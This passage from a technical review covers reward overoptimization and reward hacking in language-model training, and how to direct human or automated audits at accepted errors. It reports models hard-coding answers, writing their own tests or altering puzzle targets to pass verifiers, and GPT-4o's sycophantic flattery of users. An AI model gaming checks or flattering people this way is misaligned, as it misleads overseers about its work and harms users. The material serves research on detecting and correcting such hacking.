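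Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size ranked outputs hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Training four times on the same data left the gold score unchanged, whereas using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially. Weak evidence suggested that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, regardless of how they reached that loss.

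The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap. As *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, this comparison covers only two policy sizes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) covers 16 configurations and finds that the peak gold rating rises with the size of both the policy and the judge. But a higher peak doesn't imply a smaller gap, and the study had no repeated runs and used the same learned evaluator to assign the gold ratings and to select the checkpoints.

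Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL but did not improve the gold score at that KL. The penalty had the same effect on gold score as stopping training early. They warn that this result could be especially sensitive to the training settings, and they turned the penalty off in all their other experiments.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

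The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective can also be inverted to find the score that would make a given policy $\pi$ optimal. Relative to the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, that score is $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\beta$ is again the penalty strength. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this *implicit* score into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It has no separate reward model and doesn't sample outputs from the policy during training.

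Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset, and they used its judgments as the measure of true quality.

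The win rate rose and then fell as KL grew under all three methods, although the largest model showed little or no decline with IPO. When the penalty was weak, the best results often came after only a quarter of the training data. In those cases, training on the full dataset, as developers normally do, would have cost more and produced a worse model.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of their best-of-N formula, fits about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in $d$ but don't distinguish between the two formulas.

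Rafailov and colleagues point out that this happens even without a separate reward model because the comparisons cover a minute part of the possible outputs and leave the rest unconstrained. The blind spot is then in the policy's own implicit score. Suppose one annotator prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, any policy that keeps them equal achieves the lowest possible loss. It could give them 50% each, or 1% each with 98% for C. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted substantial probability to some outputs that were not in the data.

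The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized much less. This is probably consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters, because in direct methods one network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model. The implicit score's accuracy on comparisons was again a poor guide, with no discernible relationship to the win rate among models of the same size.

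### How many labels a nat needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true qualities of outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and only a fraction $p$ of all outputs is relevant to any given prompt. A developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy move $K$ nats from the reference policy. The gain in true quality then satisfies

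$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

There are two limits, and the lower one applies. The first is that moving $K$ nats can't raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with perfect knowledge of quality. The second comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the others, so they can at most use the data to pick the best of those $2pM$, and the best of that many normal draws is no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$ above average.

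Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes close to the bound. They compare every pair among roughly $\sqrt{2M}$ outputs, which gives a full ranking when the labels have no noise. For large budgets, the gain is at least about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ln(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$.

For the data limit to keep up with $K$, the number of labels $M$ must grow by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, for each extra nat under the upper bound. In the construction, $M$ is under a square root, so the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. A developer with 100,000 labels would therefore need about 270,000 in total to support one more nat using the first factor, or about 740,000 using the second. At $1.30 a label, the additional cost is $220,000 or $830,000. Going from 5 nats to 6 raises the limit on the gain only from $3.16\sigma$ to $3.46\sigma$. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so a developer can use the law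 to estimate how the budget should grow but not to set its size.

To test the law, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They scored 8,192 outputs for each of 128 new prompts and found the highest average gold score each proxy could reach at any N. They then repeated the test using the exponential reweighting from the exact solution instead of best-of-N.

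| Peak gold gain modelled as a straight line in | $R^2$, 0.6-billion proxy, best-of-N, no label noise |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\ln M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

Across all three sizes and both methods, the predicted form had an $R^2$ between 0.970 and 0.992 without label noise. When simulated noise reversed a third of the labels, the $R^2$ was between 0.947 and 0.963. This is good evidence that returns to data diminish very steeply. It is much weaker evidence for the square root, since $\ln M$ fits nearly as well for the smallest proxy and slightly better when that proxy's labels are noisy. The predicted form's advantage over $\ln M$ was clearer for the larger proxies.

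These fits are for the height of the peak, whereas the factors of 2.7 and 7.4 for how far the policy can usefully move come from the theory. The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would achieve. They used no human labels and didn't train a policy.

In both accounts, true quality first grows with $\sqrt{K}$, which is the $\alpha$ term in Gao and colleagues' best-of-N law. The 2022 curves then turn down, while the 2026 limit levels off. This difference comes from the scorer. Aouad and colleagues' construction uses an ideal scorer that gives each output its expected quality given the data, so an output that nobody has compared with anything gets an average score. Optimizing harder against such a scorer never lowers expected quality. A real reward model extrapolates, and it gives very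 high scores to some outputs unlike any in its data. That extrapolation probably causes the downturn, and if so, true quality may peak well before the data limit when a policy is optimized against a real reward model.

The accounts also differ on small datasets. Aouad and colleagues' curve fits smoothly from 600 comparisons upward, which suggests the threshold of 2,000 was specific to the 2022 models.

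### Equal distance, unequal exposure

All of these laws measure optimization by KL, but Gao and colleagues caution against using it to compare different methods. In their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while in best-of-N it grows with the logarithm of N. A policy can also increase KL through changes that affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score, such as preferring one synonym to another. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak gold score.

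Even within one method, policies with equal KL divergence can differ greatly in their exposure to blind spots. Beirami and colleagues show that when a developer keeps sampling until an output passes a verifier, the divergence is the logarithm of one over the pass rate. In the earlier task, where 1% of outputs are correct and 5.9% pass, the divergence is 2.8 nats and 84% of the delivered outputs are wrong. On another task with the same pass rate and a perfect verifier, the divergence is also 2.8 nats, but every delivered output is correct.

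*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in training. When trained with an objective that didn't use the reference policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model overoptimized severely, while 1-billion and 6.9-billion versions reached similar KL without immediate collapse. So a KL limit that is safe for one model may not be safe for another in the same family.

A small average divergence across prompts can hide a large change on a few of them. Suppose a policy behaves exactly like its reference on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% it always gives an answer that the reference gives once in a thousand draws. Its average KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.07 nats.

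Some researchers use the $\chi^2$ divergence instead,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1.$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence penalizes large increases in probability far more heavily than the KL divergence does. For example, one policy might always give an answer that used to appear half the time, while another raises a blind spot from 0.1% of outputs to 10%. The KL divergences are 0.69 and 0.37 nats, so the second policy has moved less by that measure. The $\chi^2$ divergences are 1.0 and 9.8, so it has moved much more by this one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared the two as penalties in five environments, and $\chi^2$ often prevented reward hacking better. According to *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), Huang and colleagues have also proved guarantees for $\chi^2$ penalties that KL penalties can't provide. Like KL, $\chi^2$ doesn't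 account for the quality of outputs.

Wahi keeps KL as the common measure but also gives each method its own budget, such as the number of samples, the training resources or the permitted edits to a prompt. This separates what a method could produce in principle from what a particular search is likely to find.

### A cautious start

A policy kept close to its reference in a first round of training can hack its reward more in a second, which suggests that distance from the reference is a poor measure of risk. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three penalty strengths, 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, where a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each version further on grade-school mathematics, using the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the proxy and the correctness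 of the final answer as true quality. They measured hacking by adding up the gap between proxy and true score over the run, counting only the stretches when the proxy was ahead. The total rose with the penalty strength, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

The evidence for this is weak. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, and three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. The penalty strength in the first round also determined the strength in the second, so the three runs differed in more than their starting points.

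The measure itself is a bigger problem. The researchers divide each score by its starting value before taking the difference, and the gap was negative most of the time. By their own definition, a negative gap means the true score had grown more than the proxy, but they interpret it as the proxy overestimating true performance. In the least conservative run, the gap fell to about minus 3 million. Their formula adds roughly 0.0000001 to each starting value to avoid dividing by zero, so a starting accuracy of zero followed by an accuracy of about 36% would produce a gap of that size. If that is what happened, the total of 31.1 isn't comparable with the other two.

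The proposed explanation doesn't fit the measurements well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes outputs less varied, which leads to exploitable errors in the reward models. But their measure of variety was almost identical in the three starting policies, and the derivation in their appendix shows variety increasing with the penalty, which contradicts the claim it is meant to prove. Disagreement among the three reward models did increase with the penalty, from 1.80 to 2.09. These results don't justify training less conservatively, but the paradox may still be real, and a developer should check for hacking after the second round no matter how cautious the first was.

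### What an average gap leaves out

The curves in all these studies are averages over many outputs. An average overestimate of 0.1 standard deviations could mean that the proxy overrates every output by 0.1, or that it overrates one output in 50 by 5 and scores the rest correctly. The first might happen when every answer is slightly padded, and the second when an occasional answer is dangerous.

Individual prompts don't follow the average curve either. Gao and colleagues list the answers that best-of-N picked with a 12-million-parameter proxy for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

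| N | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score falls and then recovers, ending higher than it was at N = 10. The correct answer to the riddle is a sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole higher, so on this prompt the gold curve shows an improvement where a person would find a mistake.

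## Where human audits should look

Suppose a policy writes 10,000 programs and a verifier accepts 6,000 of them, 300 of which are wrong. A developer can pay people to check 100 programs. If the developer picks those 100 at random from everything the policy wrote, the reviewers will find three of the accepted errors on average, and about 40 of their checks will go to programs the verifier has already rejected. Picking only from accepted programs raises the average to five. Suppose also that 180 of the 300 errors are among the 600 accepted programs for problems the policy rarely solves. If all 100 checks go to those 600 programs, the reviewers will find about 30 errors.

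### Targets that follow from the mechanism

Auditors should look at accepted outputs because those are the ones a developer delivers or training reinforces. They should favour prompts where success is rare, because a larger share of the accepted outputs there are wrong, as the mathematicians in Rao and colleagues' study found. GRPO also reinforces an accepted output more strongly when few others in its group are accepted.

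Auditors should sample outputs from the current policy. In Deng and colleagues' coding runs, most accepted errors were at first ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass, but later most were hard-coded answers. An auditor who checked only programs from early in training would have missed the change.

With graded scores, auditors should also look near the top of the range. When N is large, best-of-N almost always picks an output from there, so errors further down hardly affect it. Tail excess, which compares the highest-scoring outputs with the rest, comes from a small audit of this kind. A trained policy may instead settle on a bad output that was common at the start of training, even if another output scores higher. Auditors can allow for this by sampling the policy's outputs and adding some of its highest-scoring ones.

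In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested audits of high-scoring candidates in robot training. Their system starts from an existing example of a robot arm's movements and considers four alternatives. A video model generates a clip of what each sequence of movements would do, and a reward model scores the clips. They also ran every sequence in a simulator to measure its true quality. The reward model scored an alternative highest in 310 of 384 test situations, and 219 of those alternatives turned out worse than the existing example.

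They then trained a second model to predict *high-score mismatches*, which are alternatives with a predicted quality of at least 0.58, a true quality of at most 0.42 and a gap of at least 0.20 between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 310 alternatives, 23 met this definition. The 62 alternatives that the second model rated riskiest included 14 of these mismatches, and the 62 it rated safest included one. An auditor who checked 62 alternatives at random would expect to find four or five.

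Filtering out risky alternatives raised the trained robot's average success rate in simulation from 74.8% to 76.3% over three training runs. Kong and colleagues also trained one version of the second model to predict errors of any size and another to predict whether an alternative was worse than the existing example. With those versions, the robot's success rates were 75.6% and 75.9%. The advantage of targeting high-score mismatches was about as large as the usual variation between runs, so the evidence for that target is weak. The second model also learned from overestimates that the simulator had already exposed, so it could miss new kinds.

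### What the training record cannot show

Verdicts, scores and pass rates all come from the training record. As described earlier, Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot tell from this record whether accepted errors exist, and that even a developer who knows some exist cannot use it to identify them. No controller that uses only this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct outputs.

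Both of these further proofs swap which outputs count as correct. Suppose a verifier accepts 100 outputs, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong. Now imagine a second task with the same prompts and verifier, in which those 30 are correct and the other 70 are wrong. The verifier still accepts all 100, so training produces the same record. A monitor that labels one of these outputs an error will do so on both tasks and be mistaken on one of them. A controller that makes the 30 outputs rarer reduces errors on the first task but reduces correct outputs on the second.

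A KL penalty doesn't avoid this, because it depends only on the two policies and not on which outputs are correct. Moya and colleagues show that it does limit how far the probability of accepted errors can move from its value under the reference policy, to at most the square root of half the divergence. At 0.02 nats, that is 10 percentage points, but from 2 nats upward the bound allows any change. If training has made the policy more accurate than its reference, the penalty also brings errors back by pulling the policy toward the reference.

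These proofs concern guarantees that must hold for every possible labelling, so a monitor can still work well on a particular task. For example, a rule that flags programs containing the expected answer as a constant may catch most hard-coding. It works because whoever wrote it already knew, from something other than the record, that hard-coding was wrong.

### Why some audits must stay random

A developer who audits only hard prompts and top scores assumes that errors gather there, but the audit record can't confirm this. If the verifier has a blind spot on easy prompts, such an audit will never find it, however many outputs it checks. For this reason, Moya and colleagues' method for estimating how accepted errors affect training requires every accepted output to have a known, positive chance of audit. The estimate divides each finding by that chance, so errors that were less likely to be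 audited count for more.

A small random share of the checks meets the condition, but it finds rare problems slowly. Suppose the developer sets aside 20 of every 100 checks for accepted outputs chosen at random. If one kind of error makes up 10% of accepted outputs, those 20 checks have an 88% chance of including at least one example. If it makes up 1%, the chance is only 18%, and the developer needs ten such rounds to reach 87%.

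### Using audit labels to correct training

An audit label rules out every labelling that disagrees with it, which is why it can help where the record can't. Moya and colleagues use audit labels to build a *projected audit correction*. Ordinary training moves the policy's parameters in the direction $g_R$, which raises the acceptance rate $p$ fastest. The correction adds a second movement away from accepted errors:

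$$\dot\theta=g_R-\lambda\,P_\perp\nabla p_H.$$

Here $\nabla p_H$ is the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. $P_\perp$ removes the part of that direction along $g_R$, so the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance is rising at that moment. Since every accepted output is either correct or an error, any probability the correction takes from accepted errors must go to correct outputs.

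For example, suppose the earlier policy with three separate outputs produces the correct output 30% of the time, the accepted error 30% and the rejected output 40%. Listing the three logits in that order, ordinary training moves them in the direction (0.12, 0.12, −0.24), which favours the correct output and the error equally. The direction that raises the error fastest is (−0.09, 0.21, −0.12). Removing the part that lies along the training direction leaves (−0.15, 0.15, 0). The correction moves the opposite way, so it raises the correct output's logit, lowers the error's by the same amount and leaves the rejected output's unchanged. The error becomes rarer only once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.96, because below that the verifier's reward outweighs the correction.

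Moya and colleagues tried this on their digit-replacement task, where plain GRPO had left only 2.2% of outputs correct. With the correction, 97.2% of outputs were correct when all accepted outputs were audited, and 95.2% when each had a one-in-four chance of audit. A program could check these answers exactly, and accepted errors were common from the start, so even a partial audit found many of them.

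The method did much worse in a test by another team. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. The original correction wrecked the policy within one step, so they adapted it to their optimizer. With 28% of passes audited, accepted errors still rose from about 25% of outputs to 65%. Without the projection, they fell to 15%. Li and colleagues note that the verifier rewards accepted errors throughout, while the projection removes the part of the correction that would directly oppose that reward. They ran each version only once, and the original guarantees don't cover the adapted correction.

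### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes

Li and colleagues' own method changes the rewards themselves. Under GRPO, the same accepted error can have a large effect on the policy or none at all, depending on how many outputs in its group pass. Suppose that $k$ of the $K$ outputs in a group pass and the rest earn the same lower reward. Each pass then has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}.$$

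| Passes in a group of 16 | Advantage of each pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0 |

The 3.87 given earlier for a single pass in 16 uses the population standard deviation, while Li and colleagues use the sample standard deviation. An accepted error that is the only pass in its group gets 15 times the push of one that shares its group with 14 other passes. If all 16 outputs pass, an accepted error among them gets no push, so an audit there has no push to undo.

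To decide where to spend labels, Li and colleagues add up the advantages of all the accepted errors in a batch and ask how much each label would reduce the total. In a simple model, the passes in a group are either all accepted errors, with probability $\rho_k$, or all correct. The value per label is then

$$d_k=\frac{2\rho_k}{K}\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}.$$

The 2 appears because their penalty cancels the push toward an error and adds an equal push away from it. If passes are equally likely to be wrong in every group, a label in a one-pass group is worth almost four times as much as one in an eight-pass group. If lone passes are wrong more often, as Rao and colleagues' results suggest, the difference is larger.

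The resulting rule, *low-pass budgeted audits*, sorts the groups by number of passes and audits whole groups, starting with the fewest passes, until the available checks run out. Suppose five groups have 1, 2, 5, 8 and 14 passes, and the developer can check 30% of the 30 passes, or nine. Auditing the first three groups uses eight checks. The rule then audits the eight-pass group with a probability of one in eight, so the expected number of checks is exactly nine. Li and colleagues prove that no other rule leaves a smaller expected push toward accepted errors, as long as a label's value never rises with the number of passes. The proof covers only rules that audit whole groups, choose them by pass count alone and give every caught error the same reward.

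A caught error must also be given a new reward, and the obvious choice is the reward for an ordinary failure. In the team's coding task, a pass earns 3.5 and a valid program that fails earns 0.5. For example, a group might contain one accepted error and three failures.

| Reward for the accepted error | Its advantage | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (not caught) | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
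| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −1.5 | +0.5 |

With the ordinary failure reward, all four outputs score the same, so the group has no effect on the policy, which remains just as likely to produce the error. The *reflected penalty* is as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it, and it exactly reverses the original push. If the group contained a correct program, even the ordinary failure reward would push against the error, because the correct program would raise the group's average. The reflected penalty therefore matters most on problems that the policy can't yet solve.

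### What the low-pass audits achieved

Li and colleagues' coding task used LeetCode exercises and a 4-billion-parameter model. The everyday verifier ran either the problem's own tests or a test function the model had supplied, so the model could pass by writing an easy test. Audits used the problem's real test suite. The starting policy produced accepted errors 24% of the time. Training ran for 40 steps, with 16 programs for each of 16 problems per step. Every audited run below used the reflected penalty and an audit budget of a third of the passes.

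| Which passes the auditor checked | Accepted errors in the last 10 steps | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0 |
| Single passes at random | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | under 0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

The ranges cover three runs each, and the unaudited figure comes from one run. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first nearly eliminated accepted errors within about ten steps. It used about half as many labels because the budget was a fraction of the passes, which fell once the errors were gone. In the first five steps, 55–63% of its checks found an error, compared with 44–46% when groups were audited in random order. That difference seems too small to explain the outcome by itself, so the larger effect of each correction probably mattered too.

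Random audits also didn't stop the policy from writing programs that define their own tests. By the end of those runs, 84–95% of programs did this, including nearly all the correct ones. A correct program that defines its own tests earns full reward, which keeps the practice common, and on a harder problem the same practice produces an error that is accepted. With low-pass audits, under 0.4% of programs defined their own tests.

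In the Countdown-Code arithmetic puzzles, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and could cheat by changing the target in its own solution file. With an audit budget of 28% of passes, accepted errors ended at 0.08% of outputs under low-pass audits and 50% under random group order. Each result comes from a single run. The model trained with low-pass audits also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the held-out puzzles. On LeetCode, held-out accuracy was about the same under both.

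Targeting the lowest-pass groups didn't help without the reflected penalty. When the team audited the eight lowest-pass groups at each step and gave caught errors the ordinary failure reward, 46% of outputs were still accepted errors at the end, compared with 42% when it audited eight random groups. Even when the team checked every pass, accepted errors still made up between 1% and 21% of outputs in three runs with that reward.

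Those weaker runs also show that a good audit target can stop being useful. As hacking spread, the share of all accepted errors that fell in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%. The eight groups with the fewest passes then held no more errors than randomly chosen groups. An auditor who checked only low-pass groups would have missed this shift, but a few random checks could have revealed it.

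Low-pass audits also failed with too few labels. With 10% of passes checked, accepted errors ended at 40% and 45% in two runs, because the corrections couldn't outweigh the rewards for uncaught errors. With 20% checked, accepted errors ended below 0.3%. A much heavier penalty with 10% checked worked for about 15 steps before hacking returned. Multiplying the corrections by about three worked in a single run.

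Some audit designs use random selection and scale up each correction so that, on average, it matches a full audit. Two such designs also reduced hacking in Countdown-Code, but they left held-out accuracy 6 to 12 points below that of low-pass audits. A full audit stayed within about two points of low-pass audits, so the randomness in the scaled corrections, rather than their average, probably lowered accuracy. A developer who needs random audits for detection may do better to keep those labels out of the training update, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

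All of these auditors were automatic checks that Li and colleagues assume to be reliable. They warn that if an auditor had blind spots, training would push the policy toward them. The experiments also began after accepted errors had reached a quarter of outputs, so they don't show how well the rule works on an error that is still rare. Human auditors would also have trouble keeping up, since the LeetCode runs needed about 35 verdicts per step and a step took about three minutes.

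### Estimating the failure rate

Auditors need different samples for finding errors to correct and for measuring how common errors are. In the opening example, 600 of the 6,000 accepted programs were written for hard problems, and 30% of those were wrong. Of the other 5,400, 120 were wrong, or 2.2%. Checking only the programs for hard problems would find the most errors but give no estimate of the overall error rate, which is 5%.

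To estimate that rate as precisely as possible, the developer can use *Neyman allocation*, a rule from 1934. It divides the population into groups called strata and gives each one a number of labels in proportion to

$$\pi_j\sqrt{\theta_j(1-\theta_j)},$$

where $\pi_j$ is the stratum's share of the population and $\theta_j$ is its error rate. The square root is the standard deviation of a single check, and it is largest when half of the outputs are wrong. For the ordinary problems, the product is 0.9 × 0.147 = 0.133. For the hard ones, it is 0.1 × 0.458 = 0.046. The ordinary problems therefore get 74 of the 100 checks, even though nearly all of those programs are fine, because they make up so much of the population.

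| Where the 100 checks go | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random accepted programs | 5 | 2.2 points |
| 74 on ordinary problems, 26 on hard ones | 9 | 1.8 points |
| All on hard problems | 30 | No estimate |

Random sampling would need about 149 checks to match the precision of Neyman allocation. But a developer who wants errors to use in correcting the policy would find about three times as many by checking only the hard problems.

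Neyman allocation requires the error rates that the audit is supposed to measure, so the developer has to guess them or learn them during the audit. A poor guess about how to split the labels can make stratifying worse than not stratifying. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped a language model's answers by the model's stated confidence, then simulated human audits using a benchmark with known answers. The estimates were right on average even though the stated confidence was badly calibrated, because the method uses confidence only to sort the answers into groups.

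Dividing 200 labels equally among the strata gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Dividing them in proportion to stratum size reduced the error to 2.46, and the ideal Neyman split reduced it to 2.41. Simple random sampling would have given about 2.8. The equal split did worst because it put most of its labels on confidence levels that the model rarely reported. Choi and colleagues also considered having people measure a language-model judge's error rates and then letting the judge do the auditing. Under assumptions that favoured the judge, this reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 judge-model pairings.

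When the checks differ in cost or importance, the rule has a more general form. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, assign labels to each task in proportion to

$$\sqrt{w\,A/c},$$

where $w$ is the task's importance, $c$ is the cost of a label and $A$ is the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of an AI prediction. If checks on one task cost four times as much, that task gets half as many. Their method learns $A$ while spending the budget. On a survey with 68 questions, it matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 4.5% fewer labels. $A$ varied tenfold across the questions, but the square root reduces that to about a threefold difference in labels, so the gain was small.

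The difference between estimating and correcting may also explain why two recent proposals favour auditing opposite groups. As Li and colleagues describe it, *Audit the Group, Not the Patch* (Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, 2026) studies how to estimate the rewards that a full test suite would give to a fixed set of coding attempts. It favours groups with more passes because checking them reduces the variance of the estimate. Li and colleagues favour groups with fewer passes because an accepted error there has more influence on the policy. This may not be the whole explanation, because when Li and colleagues set audit rates to reduce variance in Countdown-Code, those rates also favoured groups with fewer passes.

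### What human reviewers notice

An audit needs a baseline because human reviewers reject some work that is already known to be good. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, compares an automated grader with software maintainers. Both judged AI-written code changes for SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues. The maintainers approved only 68% of the benchmark's own reference solutions, so METR divides their approval rate for AI-written changes by 68%. An approval rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%. Without this adjustment, ordinary strictness among reviewers would look like failure by the policy. A developer can get a similar baseline by including outputs already known to be good in an audit.

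Reviewers may also notice a problem they weren't asked to look for. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) describes an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Before release, the company's offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. It released the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

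Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting this, because they also measured how much users liked the answers.

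## How far an audit's result carries

A developer who audits the reference policy and then trains it will deploy a different policy from the one they audited. How much the audit reveals about the deployed policy depends on how far optimization has moved it and toward which outputs.

### What a clean audit guarantees

Suppose people check 3,000 random outputs from the reference policy and find no accepted errors. If accepted errors made up a fraction $p$ of its outputs, the chance of finding none would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is under 5% whenever $p$ is above about 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 0.1%.

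If the rate of accepted errors is 0.1% and they all outscore everything else, as in the earlier example of a rare blind spot, best-of-64 still has a $1-0.999^{64}$, or 6.2%, chance of returning one. At that rate, the chance can't be much higher, because best-of-N never makes an output more than N times as likely as it was before.

Training has no such cap, and a policy trained to a KL divergence of 5 nats could produce accepted errors about 80% of the time. To see why, put all accepted errors in one group and all other outputs in another. Merging outputs into groups can lower the KL divergence between two policies but never raise it. So if the trained policy produces accepted errors at rate $q$,

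$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The left side is the divergence between two policies with only two possible outcomes each. The table gives the largest $q$ the inequality allows when $p$ is 0.1%.

| KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible rate of accepted errors |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 6.9 | 100% |

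This bound is tighter than the square-root bound that Moya and colleagues use, which allows a rise of 22 percentage points at 0.1 nats. It is still a worst case, which the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective reaches when the reward model gives every accepted error the same score and everything else a single lower score. Real reward models don't score outputs this uniformly, so a real policy at 5 nats may well do much better than 80%, but the clean audit is no evidence that it will.

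A bigger audit of the reference policy barely helps. People would have to check about 264,000 outputs without finding an error to bring the worst-case error rate at 5 nats down to 50%, and about $4\times10^{23}$ to bring it down to 10%.

### Defects in the highest scores

Testing best-of-N itself has a similar limit. Gui and colleagues consider two reward models whose curves of true quality by score rank are identical except in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores. If quality lies between 0 and 1, the average quality of best-of-N under the two models differs by at most

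$$1-(1-\delta)^N\;\le\;N\delta,$$

because the curves matter differently only when the winner comes from the top $\delta$. A defect in the top 0.1% of scores can change the result of best-of-10 by at most 1 percentage point, but it can change the result of best-of-1,000 by up to 63. It stays practically invisible until N is near $1/\delta$.

Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite pool of outputs can certify that quality keeps rising beyond the size of the pool, and they advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve past that point. Extrapolating would fail in one of their simulations, where scoring errors followed a t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom. Quality was still rising at N = 512, the largest N they tried, but heavy-tailed errors like these must eventually bring it back down.

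### Error rates borrowed from another policy

Many developers have a language model judge every output and use human labels only to measure how often the judge is wrong. They then correct the judge's verdicts. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of a policy's outputs that are correct, and suppose the judge accepts correct outputs at rate $\tau$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. It accepts a fraction $A=\tau\theta+f(1-\theta)$ of all outputs. A developer who has measured the two rates on a labelled sample, getting $\tau_0$ and $f_0$, can solve for the success rate:

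$$\hat\theta=\frac{A-f_0}{\tau_0-f_0}.$$

This correction dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen proposed it for medical screening tests. It fails if the judge's error rates on the new policy, $\tau^*$ and $f^*$, differ from those on the labelled sample. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the resulting *transport bias*, which in this notation is

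$$\hat\theta-\theta=\frac{\theta(\tau^*-\tau_0)+(1-\theta)(f^*-f_0)}{\tau_0-f_0}.$$

For example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of the reference policy's correct outputs and 10% of its wrong ones. The reference policy is right 55% of the time, so the judge accepts 54% of its outputs, and correcting for those two acceptance rates returns the true 55%. After training, the policy is right only 50% of the time, but its wrong outputs look better and the judge accepts 40% of them. The judge now accepts 65% of all outputs, and the same correction gives 69%, so accuracy appears to have risen 14 points when it actually fell 5.

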